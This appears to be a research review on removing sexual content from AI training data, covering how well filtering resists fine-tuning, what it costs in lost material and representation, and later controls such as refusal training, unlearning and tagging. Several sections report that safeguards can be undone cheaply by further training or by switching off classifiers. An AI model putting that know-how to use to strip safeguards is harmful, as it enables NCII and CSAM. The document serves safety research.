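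Stability AI released the first version of Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with a licence, a user agreement and a classifier that blocked explicit images. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that none of these was a substantial barrier to misuse, because people who ran the model on their own computers could ignore the terms and switch off the classifier.

Restraints added in post-training are harder to remove because they are part of the parameters, but O'Brien and colleagues report that people could consistently undo existing ones with several hundred steps of further training or fewer. This is probably because post-training changes behaviour superficially and leaves the underlying abilities intact, so a little retraining brings them back. If the model never formed the ability, someone has to find suitable examples and pay for enough computing time to teach it.

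Developers seldom report how well their models hold up to further training. Kamachee and colleagues examined ten developers of open-weight video generators, and none mentioned testing what their model could produce after further training on explicit material.

### What happened when Stability AI filtered its data

Version 1 of Stable Diffusion was trained on loosely filtered web images and became the dominant model for making NCII. In November 2022, Stability AI released version 2.0, trained on data from which it had removed adult images but not images of children. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, presented this as a way to prevent CSAM, telling users "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*.

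Some users accused the company of censorship, and one group planned to raise money for models without restrictions. Mostaque replied that people could restore sexual content by training the model further. He also said that adding something to a model is much easier than removing it, and compared Stable Diffusion to a pizza base that users could top as they liked. The company therefore did not intend the filter to stop users who were determined to restore sexual content.

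Stability AI loosened the filter within weeks, for version 2.1. In July 2023 it released a larger model, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), without saying how much sexual material was in the training data. Kamachee and colleagues infer from how people used SDXL that the company had gone back to training on such material.

They searched a popular model-sharing site for variants (copies of a model that users have trained further) and counted those tagged as sexual. The last two rows of this table are derived from their figures.

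| | Version 1 | Version 2 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual variants | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Sexual variants for each other variant | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Other variants | About 76,000 | About 930 | About 28,000 |
| Sexual share of all variants | 33% | 17% | 41% |

Version 2 had about 200 times fewer sexual variants than version 1, but it also had about 80 times fewer other variants, because few people used it. The ratio of sexual to other variants fell by a factor of about 2.5, and this is a fairer measure of the filter's effect.

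The ratio could still understate the filter's effect. One Reddit user wrote that version 2.0 was "abandoned because it can not generate any NSFW content". If people who wanted sexual images were also making many of the other variants, their departure would have lowered both counts, and the filter would have caused some of the general neglect of version 2.0.

Other changes also made version 2 unpopular. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology*, reported that celebrities and the styles of particular artists became harder to generate, as well as sexual content. Mostaque attributed the problems with celebrities and artists' styles to the new text encoder, whose training data contained fewer of both. Someone making sexual images of celebrities would have found both the nudity and the celebrities harder to generate, so even the ratio partly reflects the change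 of encoder.

Stability AI acknowledged when it released version 2.1 that users had to learn new ways of writing prompts. The strict filter had also made ordinary portraits harder to produce. Version 1 was still available and, by Stability AI's account, had already led to hundreds of other models.

The rise with SDXL is also hard to interpret. Sexual images may have returned to the training data, although in Wu and colleagues' test the original SDXL produced a smaller share of unsafe images than version 2.1. Or people may have chosen SDXL because it produced better images overall, then trained it to produce sexual content themselves. In that case, its popularity would show that users will retrain a model they like, whatever the developer filtered out.

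Kamachee and colleagues also searched the site for images using three terms for sexual content. They found 128 results for version 2, compared with at least 179,000 for version 1 and 300,000 for SDXL. They don't give matching counts of other images, so readers cannot adjust these figures for how little people used version 2. They acknowledge that changes in the models' design and the community's preferences may explain part of the pattern.

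### A filtered video generator that people still use for sexual content

Alibaba's Wan 2.1 is a less encouraging case. The company reports in *Wan* (2025) that it filtered inappropriate content from its training data. Yet *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a study of non-consensual intimate imagery posted on a 4chan board from January to March 2026, attributes 66.5 percent of the videos to Wan and about 42 percent of the images to the Stable Diffusion family.

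Wan's general popularity explains some of this. Kamachee and colleagues compared Wan's share of sexual material with its share of other material among ten families of open-weight video generators.

| Where they searched | Wan's share of other results | Wan's share of sexual results |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit forums | 16% | 40% |
| Models on the sharing site and an archive of it | 41% | 62% |
| Videos on the sharing site | 91% | 94% |

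Wan was hardly more dominant in sexual content than in everything else by the count of videos, but people did favour it for sexual content by the other two counts. The comparison depends on search results reflecting use, and the video counts cover only the four families that the site let the researchers search for.

Developers' statements about filtering also poorly predicted how people used the models. Mochi 1, whose developer published nothing about filtering, made up 14 percent of the non-sexual models on the sharing site and its archive but less than 1 percent of the sexual ones. People probably choose a generator mainly for the quality of its videos and the variants others have made.

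Whatever filtering Alibaba did was not enough to drive people who wanted sexual videos away from Wan. Wan's popularity doesn't establish that the filter failed, though, since users may have trained the model on what it lacked.

### Retraining a language model that never learned the facts

The strongest evidence that filtering can hold up when a model is modified comes from research on biological threats rather than sexually explicit material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One model was trained on the full corpus, and others on a corpus without documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed 8 to 9 percent of the documents, and a milder version used a classifier to keep some harmless ones in the final stage of training.

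The researchers tested the models on questions about biology related to threats but fairly harmless in itself. They discarded multiple-choice questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the rest, the unfiltered model answered 44 percent correctly and the model with the milder filter 34 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Their general knowledge was about the same as the unfiltered model's.

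O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on biology papers. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the post-training safeguards in the comparison could withstand.

Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text also didn't teach the filtered models the removed material, but it quickly undid circuit-breaking, a post-training method that disrupts how a model processes a dangerous subject. Friedrich and colleagues got a different result with image generators, where further training on entirely safe pictures raised the clean model's unsafe output by 8.7 percentage points. An image generator can assemble a nude from things it already draws, but Wikipedia text doesn't supply the details of a laboratory procedure.

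Even for biology, filtering did not stop the models from answering questions when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. No combination of defences held when they also retrained the model.

O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Someone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think getting good text to train on would be harder. The dataset of biology papers, along with related datasets and tests, cost its developers more than $200,000 to create.

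### Does the protection grow with the model?

Two studies from 2026 examine whether filtering lasts longer in larger models. Rathi and Radford filtered medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They reported that removing individual tokens set the largest model back 7,000-fold in computation, while removing whole documents set it back only about 30-fold. These figures measure how much ability was missing after pretraining, and restoring that ability took much less computation than building it would have.

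Durability was measured by retraining the filtered models on medical papers until they matched an unfiltered model. The comparison was a model that had learned the medical text and then undergone unlearning, a post-training method meant to erase a subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much retraining text as the unlearned one. The model filtered by document, the method most developers use, needed only 1.5 times as much.

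Larger models needed less retraining, in proportion to their original training, to restore what had been removed. That proportion fell faster for unlearned models than for filtered ones, so filtering became more robust relative to unlearning as models grew.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins and their close relatives from the training data, then trained the filtered models on viral proteins until they matched unfiltered models at predicting these proteins. The table shows how much computation this retraining took, in exaFLOPs (billions of billions of arithmetic operations). The figures for the two smaller models use the researchers' conversion for the largest one.

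| Parameters | Computation to recover | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 |

Larger models learned faster from each retraining step, but they had lost more and so needed more retraining overall. Retraining cost more for larger models, but even the largest recovered for less than $80. The researchers also estimate that retraining the models from *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text.

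The two studies appear to disagree about scale. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share of their original training tokens to recover, whereas Rathi and Radford found that they needed a smaller share. Part of the difference may come from how much text each model was trained on. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text, so the same amount of retraining would be a smaller share for a larger model. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same 315 billion tokens. They also trained each model only once, so small differences between sizes could be due to chance.

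Both studies suggest that filtering removes more ability from larger models, but developers can't reliably use either one to predict how hard it would be to undo a filter on a model hundreds of times larger than those studied.

### Why sexual content is probably easier to restore

The main obstacle O'Brien and colleagues describe is getting the right text, but lawful pornography is easy to find. LAION-5B alone linked to roughly 175 million images that LAION's detector classified as not safe for work, and explicit text is also common on the web. The sequences of the viral proteins are also mostly public, and the protein models relearned them with little compute.

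How well removal holds also depends on the kind of ability removed. Writing an ordinary sex scene probably requires few rare facts. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models from Maini and colleagues on 3,900 examples of compliance with harmful requests, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one. Those requests weren't specifically sexual, but complying with them also required little precise knowledge, so this result is probably a better guide to erotica than the biology result is.

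An image generator trained on filtered data has to learn what explicit images look like, which is more like filling a gap in its knowledge, but it can build on the related images that the filter left in. Creţu and colleagues concluded from tests with a harmless character that further training undoes even perfect filtering.

None of these experiments measured how much retraining a model needs after a developer removes lawful explicit material. For image generators, a useful experiment would measure whether a filtered model needs minutes or weeks more computing time than an unfiltered one to reach the same quality. Results for adult material wouldn't be enough to answer the question for CSAM, which offenders can't obtain as openly.

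### Friction as a more modest goal

A developer may still want to filter if the aim is to discourage some people through extra effort, without stopping everyone. Kamachee and colleagues defend this goal for NCII. Many of the people who make it are teenagers with little technical skill, who may give up if a model can't produce it as downloaded. The researchers compare this to online piracy, citing work in which removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent, even though determined users could still find it.

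The comparison is imperfect, because a search engine that hides a link makes every user's search harder, while a data filter mainly adds work for the first person who retrains the model. That person can share the retrained model, and others only have to find and download it. If retraining cost $80 and 1,000 people used the model, the cost would be eight cents per person.

How much effort those later users still need depends largely on the sites that host variants. In May 2025, one large site banned models made to imitate real people. Users saved more than 5,000 of them and uploaded them to another site, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests. The ban made the models harder to find for a while, but no one had to retrain them.

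How much a filter deters people also depends on what other models they can use. People who disliked version 2 of Stable Diffusion didn't need to retrain it, because they could keep using version 1. Their choice shows that a filter can make a model unattractive when an unfiltered one is available, but not how many people would have given up if every good model had been filtered. Stability AI couldn't recall the copies of version 1 already downloaded, so a filter on a new model has its full effect only once the older models are too poor to be worth using.

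## What useful material and ability is lost?

Every filter for sexual content also deletes text and images that no usage policy forbids. Researchers know a fair amount about which people and subjects this removes from the data, but much less about which abilities the trained models lack as a result.

### People and subjects missing from text

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined the pages that C4's word list deleted. The list's compilers wanted to keep rude words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions, and they included ordinary words such as "sex". The list deleted about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8 percent, but those pages held 21 percent of the text. Deleted pages were on average more than three times as long as those kept, presumably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word.

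The researchers grouped 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine and health, or about law and politics. Some of the remaining 69 percent may have been abusive, since the list also contains slurs. But a developer who wanted to remove only pornography would have lost about two other pages for every pornographic one.

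The researchers also searched for 22 kinds of words about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. Words for sexual orientation had the strongest association with deletion. In samples of 50 deleted pages, 22 percent of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36 percent of those that mentioned "gay" were harmless. Several discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

Most of the deleted pages in those samples were therefore sexual or offensive, and even a perfect pornography filter would have removed many mentions of lesbians, though it would have kept the harmless pages. Because the filter also removed pornography, the mentions left in C4 may be less sexual on average than they were before filtering, but the audit did not compare the two.

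The gap between dialects was larger. Using a model trained on 60 million tweets with known locations, the researchers estimated that the list removed 42 percent of pages in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent in White-aligned English. The model may be less accurate on web pages than on tweets, but probably not by enough to explain so wide a gap. Pages in African American English are rare in C4 mainly for reasons other than the word list, since they made up 0.07 percent of pages after filtering and, judging by the deletion rates, only about 0.11 percent before.

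The researchers predict that models trained on such data will do poorly on text by and about minorities, but they did not train models to test this. They advise developers not to use word lists.

Stranisci and Hardmeier looked for a similar effect on named people. They took five samples of Common Crawl from August 2024, each with about 103,000 pages, and matched the names in them to a database of 10.8 million people. They then ran seven filters and counted the mentions each one removed. In the table, "post-colonial" roughly means people from formerly colonised countries, and includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

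| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Word list of hate speech | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's hate speech classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| A profanity classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
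| Quality filter based on pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

C4's word list removed 4.2 percent of the sentences that named Western women and 2.3 percent of those that named Western men. The other word list and the three classifiers removed less than 1 percent in every group. This test removed only the sentences that contained a listed word, but C4's rule deletes the whole page, so the losses in C4 itself were probably larger.

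The word list only slightly lowered women's share of all mentions in the corpus, from 21.5 percent to 21.2 percent. The quality filters had a much larger effect in the opposite direction. The filter based on pages linked from Reddit raised women's share to about 25 percent because it removed more sentences about men.

Some of the removed sentences about women were ones a developer would want to remove. Among the Western women in the sentences that the word lists and classifiers removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the top five in the unfiltered samples. The figure for men may include more false positives, because one of the words that matched most often was "dick", which is also a man's first name.

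### Fewer women in pictures

For DALL-E 2, OpenAI measured how filtering affected a model as well as the data. It trained two versions of its earlier generator, GLIDE, with identical settings, one on the full dataset and the other on data without the sexual and violent images its filters had caught. The filtered version produced fewer explicit images, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version showed more men than women, and the filtered version showed almost only men.

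OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14 percent and of "man" by 6 percent. OpenAI suggests that its dataset may have shown women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers may have flagged images of women too often.

The caption counts imply that the ratio of "woman" to "man" fell by less than a tenth, which seems too little to fully explain why female chief executives nearly vanished from the pictures. Perhaps the filter removed far more images of women in some settings than in others, or the model amplified a small imbalance. OpenAI did not publish counts for the prompt, so outsiders can't tell how large the change was.

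To repair the imbalance, OpenAI gave some of the remaining images more weight in training. In its example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes half the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. Dogs then make up a third of the remaining images, so counting each dog image twice restores the balance.

A real dataset has too many categories to adjust by hand. OpenAI therefore trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, showing it equal numbers from each. If f is the estimated chance that an image came from the unfiltered dataset, its weight is:

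w = f / (1 − f)

In the pet example, dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered images and 1/3 of the filtered ones. For a picture of a dog, f should therefore be (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6, which gives a weight of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. For a cat, f is about 0.43 and the weight is 0.75, so a dog picture counts twice as much as a cat picture.

The classifier has to be fairly crude for this to work. A perfect one would learn exactly which images the filter deletes. It would then give every surviving image the same weight, because the filter kept them all, and the imbalance would remain. OpenAI used a simple classifier built on CLIP, which could recognise the broad categories the filter had thinned out but not the filter's exact rule.

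After further training with these weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts where OpenAI had noticed a bias. With the weights applied, "woman" appeared about 1 percent less often in the captions than before filtering, and "man" about 1 percent more often. OpenAI's post swaps the two figures, but The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer* gives them correctly.

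If a filter removed every picture of breastfeeding, weighting couldn't restore the subject, because there would be no images left to weight. If the filter left only a few, large weights would make the model learn from those few pictures repeatedly. That could lead it to copy them, since OpenAI found in the same project that its models reproduced training images that had many near-duplicates in the data. Weighting also aims only to match the unfiltered data, and the model trained on that data already drew more male than female chief executives.

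For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and used narrower filters for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery (*DALL·E 3 System Card*, 2023). OpenAI reports that this gave it more training images and reduced the model's bias against drawing women, but it gives no figures for either.

When early users' requests to DALL-E 3 led to pictures of people, those people tended to be white, young and female. Looser filters may be the reason women were not scarce, but the model also differed from DALL-E 2 in other ways. An early version sometimes drew suggestive pictures in response to innocent prompts, including one about a picnic in a park, and OpenAI noticed this most in pictures of women. Keeping more images of women in the training data may have meant keeping more sexualised ones.

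Evidence from Stable Diffusion is mixed on whether filtering worsens stereotypes. Wu and colleagues used versions 1.5, 2.1 and XL to generate 50 images for each of ten occupations and ten descriptions such as "attractive person" and "thug". The table shows how often the more common gender appeared on average in each group of prompts, and the results for two individual prompts.

| | Version 1.5 (unfiltered) | Version 2.1 (filtered) | XL (filtering undisclosed) |
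|---|---|---|---|
| More common gender, occupations | 92% | 96% | 99% |
| More common gender, descriptions | 89% | 86% | 91% |
| Men among pictures of a CEO | 98% | 91% | 100% |
| Women among pictures of an attractive person | 82% | 63% | 81% |

The filtered version was more one-sided on occupations but less so on descriptions, and it generated slightly more female CEOs than the unfiltered version, the reverse of OpenAI's result. A filter that removed many sexualised pictures of women could explain the drop for "attractive person". But version 2.1 also had a new text encoder, so none of these changes can be attributed to the filter alone. OpenAI's experiment is better evidence because its two models differed only in their data.

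### Side effects of removing children

Creţu and colleagues tested for side effects more systematically, using their models trained without most images of children. They first compared generated images with real ones from four collections, using a general measure of image quality. Filtering made no significant difference in all but two cases. They then gave each model the prompts "playground", "woman" and "mother", 50 times apiece, and asked people to judge the images.

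Filtering LAION-Face made it harder for the model to generate playgrounds, but filtering CC3M did not. Every image in LAION-Face contains a human face, and the faces in playgrounds are mostly children's, so the filter probably removed most playground images. In CC3M, 58 percent of the images contain no people, so enough images of empty playgrounds probably remained for the model to learn from.

Filtering did not make adult women harder to generate. In some tests it made "mother" easier, perhaps because pictures of mothers without children are simpler to learn. But it changed how the women looked. Mothers appeared older with both datasets, and with LAION-Face the prompts "mother" and "woman" produced more paintings and other stylised images. The researchers also noticed more mothers with head coverings, but did not measure this.

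False alarms might have caused these changes, so the researchers trained two more models using filters that wrongly flagged far fewer images. With LAION-Face, mothers no longer looked significantly older and women no longer looked more stylised. With CC3M, the filter with fewer false alarms caused new problems, including fewer playgrounds and more stylised mothers. There is no obvious reason why removing fewer harmless images would make playgrounds less common. Some of these differences may be due to chance, given 50 images per prompt and one model per filter.

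Creţu and colleagues expect a larger dataset to reduce the difficulty with playgrounds, because more pictures of them would survive filtering, but they expect the changes in appearance to remain. If a filter removes a larger share of the pictures of young mothers than of older ones, the mothers in the remaining pictures will be older on average, whatever the dataset's size. A nudity filter could have a similar effect on pictures of breastfeeding, swimming or life-drawing classes, but this experiment did not test one.

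### Can a model draw bodies without having seen nudes?

There is only weak evidence that removing nudity from training data makes an image generator worse at drawing people. Users of Stable Diffusion have long complained that it does, and the idea is plausible because art students learn anatomy by drawing nude models.

The best support comes from Stability AI's own account of Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose strict filter made portraits worse. Weights & Biases' *Stable Diffusion 2.1* attributes the better portraits in version 2.1 to a looser filter. But portraits in version 2.0 may have suffered because the filter also removed pictures of clothed people, not because it removed nudes. If so, a more precise filter could have removed the pornography without the same damage. The improvement in version 2.1 fits either explanation, because the looser filter let both kinds of picture back in.

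Users made the same complaint about Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in June 2024. Techzine's *Stable Diffusion 3 is a step back for AI images of humans* describes pictures of people with three legs and arms that merged into legs. Many users blamed the removal of adult images. The model's developers did filter out explicit content before training, as they state in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024).

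Justin Maier, the head of the model-sharing site Civitai, also blamed Stability AI's concern with safety, according to 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever*. He had earlier made the same complaint about Stable Diffusion XL, arguing that leaving genitals out of the training data made fingers look wrong. His site hosts models for making pornography, so he is not a neutral judge. 404 Media could not establish whether the filter was responsible, and Stability AI did not respond to questions.

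The lack of nudes may not fully explain why the model drew bodies poorly. The developers also removed near-duplicates and images with low scores for attractiveness, and either step could have removed useful pictures of people. Some users got better-drawn bodies by adding sexual terms to the negative prompt, which tells a generator what to avoid. A negative prompt can't supply anatomy that a model never learned, so if the added terms caused the improvement, the model could already draw bodies better than it did by default.

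Stability AI later admitted that the release "didn't fully meet our standards". PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Can Generate Pictures of Women Lying Down on Grass* (2024) reports that the company announced version 3.5 that October with a picture of a woman lying on grass, the subject that had produced some of the worst results. One good picture doesn't show what had gone wrong or what fixed it.

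None of these accounts compares two models that differ only in whether they trained on nudes. Friedrich and colleagues found no loss of image quality in their controlled comparison, but their scores don't measure anatomical accuracy. A better test would remove nudes from one model's data and the same number of pictures of clothed people from another's. Judges could then count misplaced limbs in difficult poses, such as lying down or doing gymnastics. If both models did equally badly, the problem would be too few pictures of people in the data, not the lack of nudes.

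### Sexual health and content moderation

The C4 audit gives some reason to worry that filtering could worsen a model's answers about sexual health. The blocklist removed pages about medicine and health, and a page about condoms or consent is likely to contain the word "sex".

Losing such pages doesn't necessarily make a model's answers worse. Basic facts about contraception appear on so many medical pages that a model can probably learn them from the ones a filter leaves. A model is more likely to miss advice that appears on few pages, often in blunt language. HIV prevention for gay men may be an example, especially since C4's blocklist removed many pages that mention sexual orientation.

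Rathi and Radford's models lost medical knowledge when medical text was filtered out, but a pornography filter removes far less medical text. Researchers could measure the damage by asking the same sexual-health questions of two base models, one trained with the filter and one without it. Testing a finished chatbot would not be enough, because post-training may have taught it to avoid questions about anal sex that it could otherwise answer.

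Sometimes the policy itself rules out the useful material. OpenAI lists nudity in a medical context among the harmful outputs of early versions of DALL-E 3 and used those examples to improve the system. The system could therefore refuse a nurse who wants an illustration for a leaflet on breast self-examination, even if the model had learned to draw it well.

The loss for content moderation has at least been measured. Longpre and colleagues found that filtering made models slightly worse at recognizing toxic text, which matters only to a developer who wants to use the filtered model for moderation.

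A developer who deletes explicit images from a generator's training data may still need to keep a collection of them for training its moderation tools. OpenAI, for example, built a separate classifier to catch suggestive images in DALL-E 3's output. Early versions often missed pictures in which only a small area was offensive, so OpenAI took 100,000 harmless images and pasted part of a suggestive image over a fifth of each. Training on these raised the classifier's detection rate from 48 to 64 percent on a set of 64 especially difficult images. Checking three overlapping parts of each image raised it to 78 percent.

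## When is removing data better than controlling the model later?

Removing data makes most sense when a developer wants to deny an ability to every user in every context and doesn't expect to change its mind. This is true of CSAM for every developer. It often isn't true of lawful adult material, because whether that material is acceptable depends on context and companies keep revising their rules about it. For lawful adult material, later controls are usually more useful if the developer keeps the model on its own servers. Removal becomes more attractive if the developer plans to publish the weights.

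The main later controls are refusal training, unlearning (further training meant to erase a subject) and filters on prompts and outputs.

| Method | Can it take context into account? | Can the developer change it without retraining? | Can it vary by customer? | Does it survive release of the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing data | Only the context within each document | No | Only with a separate model for each group | Yes, until someone trains the model on such material |
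| Refusal training | Yes, the whole conversation | Partly, if the model follows instructions about what to refuse | Partly, in the same way | Yes, but brief retraining can undo it |
| Unlearning | Very little | No | Only with a separate copy for each group | Yes, but it is usually easier to reverse than removal |
| Filters on prompts and outputs | Yes, including facts about the user | Yes | Yes | No |

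### What later controls can distinguish

OpenAI decided to block spoken requests for erotica in the voice version of GPT-4o because it thought erotic speech might be more evocative or harmful than the same content in text. Removing data couldn't make that distinction, because GPT-4o uses a single neural network for both speech and text, and deleting erotic writing from its pretraining corpus would have affected both. A filter on the voice service can treat them differently, but it would also stop a novelist from dictating a love scene.

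A model that has learned to follow instructions about refusals can also vary what it refuses without retraining. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes a chain of command in which the company's rules come first, then those of the business using the model, then the user's wishes. Most of the guidelines are defaults that businesses and users can override, so a publisher of romance novels and a homework service could get different behaviour from the same model. OpenAI also announced separate rules for users aged 13 to 17 in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). To get the same variety by removing data, OpenAI would have to pretrain a model for each group.

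Unlearning is almost as inflexible as removal and tends to be less thorough. Its main advantage is that developers can apply it to a model they have already trained. Maini and colleagues cite earlier research as showing that unlearning unsafe information is "difficult, if not impossible". In the experiments on medical text, however, removing whole documents, as most developers do, was only somewhat harder to undo than unlearning, so the choice between the two may matter less than it seems. Developers have to remove CSAM from the data, because unlearning leaves the illegal images in their dataset.

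Filters are the easiest control to add or replace. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI released a tool for detecting CSAM, announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. A company can put a tool like that in front of models it trained years earlier.

### OpenAI's case for acting late

According to OpenAI's GPT-4o system card (August 2024), the company does most of its effective testing and mitigation after pretraining because filtering the data "cannot address nuanced and context-specific harms". OpenAI still filters some data as an additional layer of defence. The card lists graphic sexual material and CSAM for the image datasets, and CSAM, hateful content, violence and information about weapons of mass destruction for data in general. It doesn't mention lawful erotic text, which OpenAI had removed for GPT-4, but the list gives only examples, so the company may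 still have been removing it.

The card offers some evidence that post-training carries over to new situations, because the refusals OpenAI had taught for text worked almost as well in speech. When OpenAI converted its written safety tests to speech, the model avoided unsafe answers 93 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent in text. It avoided refusing harmless requests 82 percent of the time in speech and 81 percent in text.

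These results don't show that later controls did more than the data filter, because OpenAI didn't report results for a version of GPT-4o trained without the filter. The argument about context is stronger than the measurements. It also suits a company that keeps its models on its own servers, where users can't switch off the later controls.

### The case for acting early

Maini and colleagues argue that safety training mostly hides what a model learned in pretraining, a view they summarise as "alignment is not unlearning". After ordinary safety training, all their models refused nearly all harmful requests, but later training on school mathematics made the model pretrained on unfiltered web text almost four times as likely to comply with them.

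That result is a problem for any company that lets customers train its model further. A customer training the model to be a better mathematics tutor might weaken its refusals without noticing. But the result doesn't show that the company should have deleted the harmful pages, since the model pretrained only on the safest pages did slightly worse on the same test. Maini and colleagues argue for keeping much of the harmful text in a changed form.

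### Rewriting harmful text

Their first method was to have a small Llama model rewrite pages with harm scores from 1 to 3, adding context and explaining the risks. One page showed a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, with little besides a caption and a comment form. In the rewrite, a child asks about the postcard and a parent explains what lynching was and its connection to racism. A model trained on the rewrite can still learn about the event without learning to present it as a souvenir.

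The researchers turned the worst pages, those with scores of 4 and 5, into dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why. Sexual or adult content was one of the categories. They then turned these dialogues into articles with moral lessons, so that the model would also be trained on the same ideas outside conversations.

Adding the rewritten pages lowered the rate of compliance after the mathematics training from 38.8 to 33.6 percent. Adding the refusals lowered it further to 25.1 percent, and adding the moral lessons to 20.0 percent.

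Rewriting is probably less useful for pornography than for history, because a pornographic story usually contains few facts worth saving, while the page about Duluth records an event a model ought to know about. Rewriting might help more with the useful pages that sexual-content filters delete by mistake. For example, a crude forum thread about contraception could become a plain page of advice, though readers who wanted blunt language might find it less helpful.

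If a model learns throughout pretraining to refuse sexual requests, a developer that later decides to allow lawful erotica may find the refusals hard to remove. Maini and colleagues wanted this persistence, but it is an advantage only while the policy stays the same.

### Tagging text instead of deleting it

A developer can also leave unwanted text in the training data and label it. Maini and colleagues inserted a special marker into passages that their classifiers had rated unsafe, at random positions amounting to 5 percent of each passage's length. They never put the marker in safe text, so the model learned to predict it only near harmful material.

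They used the model's predictions of the marker to steer its writing. At each step, their search method considers several possible continuations and calculates how likely the marker is to follow each one. It discards the half with the highest marker probabilities and continues with the most likely of the rest. For example, if four of eight possible continuations of a story resembled tagged text, those four would normally be dropped.

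The full method, which combined rewriting, refusals, moral lessons and tags, cut compliance with harmful requests from 38.8 to 8.4 percent, but when the researchers introduced the tags only in post-training, compliance was about 30 percent. They tested one small model size on many kinds of harm, so the figures for sexual requests alone could be quite different.

The effect on over-refusal is unclear. The paper mentions a modest loss of helpfulness in its introduction but found none in its test on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects.

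An earlier experiment used labels in plain English. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) scored 2,000-token samples of text for toxicity with Perspective. They then added an introduction, such as "This is a toxic post" or "This is a non-toxic post", to 90 percent of the samples that scored 0.5 or more and 90 percent of those that scored below 0.1. For comparison, they trained other models on data in which they had replaced the toxic samples, about 4 percent of the total, with non-toxic ones.

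They then gave each model the openings from RealToxicityPrompts and measured the share of openings for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. Filtering reduced that share by 17 percent compared with training on untreated data. Labelling reduced it by 61 percent, averaged over models of two sizes and two lengths of training.

The larger figure depends on an instruction to write non-toxic text, which Prabhumoye and colleagues put before every opening. They report that this instruction added about 54 percentage points to the reduction, so without it labelling reduced toxic output by only about 7 percent, less than filtering did. Labels seem to make a model easier to control, but they have little effect without such an instruction.

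That makes labelling a good fit for a hosted service, where the company can add the instruction to every request. It suits open-weight models poorly, because anyone who downloads the model can leave the instruction out or ask for toxic text using the words the model learned to associate with it. The search method used by Maini and colleagues has a similar weakness, because a user with the weights can generate text without the search. But their model was safer than the standard one even without it, so some of the protection was in the weights.

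Models trained on labelled data can also still recognise unwanted text. Prabhumoye and colleagues tested such models on four detection tasks, including one for lewd language, and found that they did 1.3 percent better on average than models trained on untreated data. In principle, a developer could label explicit writing in the same way, then instruct the model to produce non-explicit text by default and drop the instruction for verified adults. Neither team tested labels made specifically for sexual content.

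### Suppressing sexual content in a finished model

*Prototype Language Models* offers a way to suppress sexual content after training, but only in a model designed for it. The largest model in the paper has 1.6 billion parameters and bases each prediction partly on a few of 16,384 prototypes. A prototype is a learned pattern that corresponds to a group of similar contexts in the training data. One might favour the names of rivers and lakes, and another the words that follow "National Research".

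Each active prototype raises or lowers the score of every word the model could write next. To suppress sexual content, *Prototype Language Models* compares the words that each prototype favours with a list of sexual keywords, which flags 86 prototypes. It then changes the scores as follows:

new score = ordinary score + α × (contribution of the flagged prototypes)

The ordinary score already includes an active prototype's contribution once, so setting α to −1 would cancel it. The experiment used −5, which pushes the model away from words that the flagged prototypes normally make more likely.

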